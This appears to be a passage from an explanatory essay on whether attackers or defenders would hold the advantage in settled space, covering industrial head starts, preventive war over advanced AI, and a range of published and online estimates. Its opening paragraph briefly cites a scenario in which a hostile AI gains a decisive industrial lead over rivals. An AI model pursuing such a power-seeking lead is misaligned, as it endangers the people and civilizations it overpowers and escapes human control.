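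The same technology makes a rival in the same planetary system more dangerous. A ten-month head start makes one side 1.8 times as large as the other if both sides' industries double every year, but about a thousand times as large if they double every month. With that advantage, the larger side can wear down a well-protected civilization using less than 1 percent of its own output. The hostile AI in *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* gains its lead in a similar way.

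A side that expected to fall behind might attack before the other's industry had grown. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI or deny them to rivals. The temptation would be stronger if falling behind looked permanent. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely. A country that expected to be left out would then have its last chance to change the outcome by force before the systems were settled.

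Forethought considers this kind of defense dominance plausible, but notes that earlier periods of it were temporary. Attackers eventually overcame both castles and trenches. Defense dominance could last much longer in space if civilizations ran out of new technologies to discover.

### How far opinions differ

There is no agreed estimate of whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in space. One commenter in an online discussion of competition between value systems gave about an 80 percent chance that defenders have the advantage in most respects. The commenter reasoned that space is vast and crossing it takes a lot of resources, so whoever reaches a resource first can protect it with a small part of what it yields. But the commenter noted that the most efficient large structures might be too slow to dodge, in which case defense would take a lot of resources.

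This commenter used "defense-dominant" to mean that the first owners of resources can keep others from taking them with little effort. That judgment is about conquest and has little bearing on coercion or extermination. The commenter explicitly set aside vacuum decay, because nobody gains resources from it, and gave a roughly 40 percent chance that something like it is achievable.

A writer on space governance estimated that a star system could hold off an equal attacker with a fifth, or perhaps a twentieth, of the energy the attacker used. An attacker with a thousand times the resources could overcome either advantage. The writer also expected attackers to do well in the first years after settlers arrive, before they have built much, and in wars between biological people, whom radiation can kill over large areas.

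Others think attackers have the advantage. One commenter argued that releasing a lot of energy is easy, while building something that can withstand a nuclear weapon is very hard, but concluded that the true balance between attack and defense is unknown. Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, argues that improvements in weapons, maneuvering and tracking give attackers the advantage in space and make conflict more likely. He is writing about the US Space Force and its current rivals, whose satellites are close together and easy to track. Millidge is writing about opponents millions of light-years apart, so both could be right. A civilization that started dispersing today would begin under the conditions Goodman describes.
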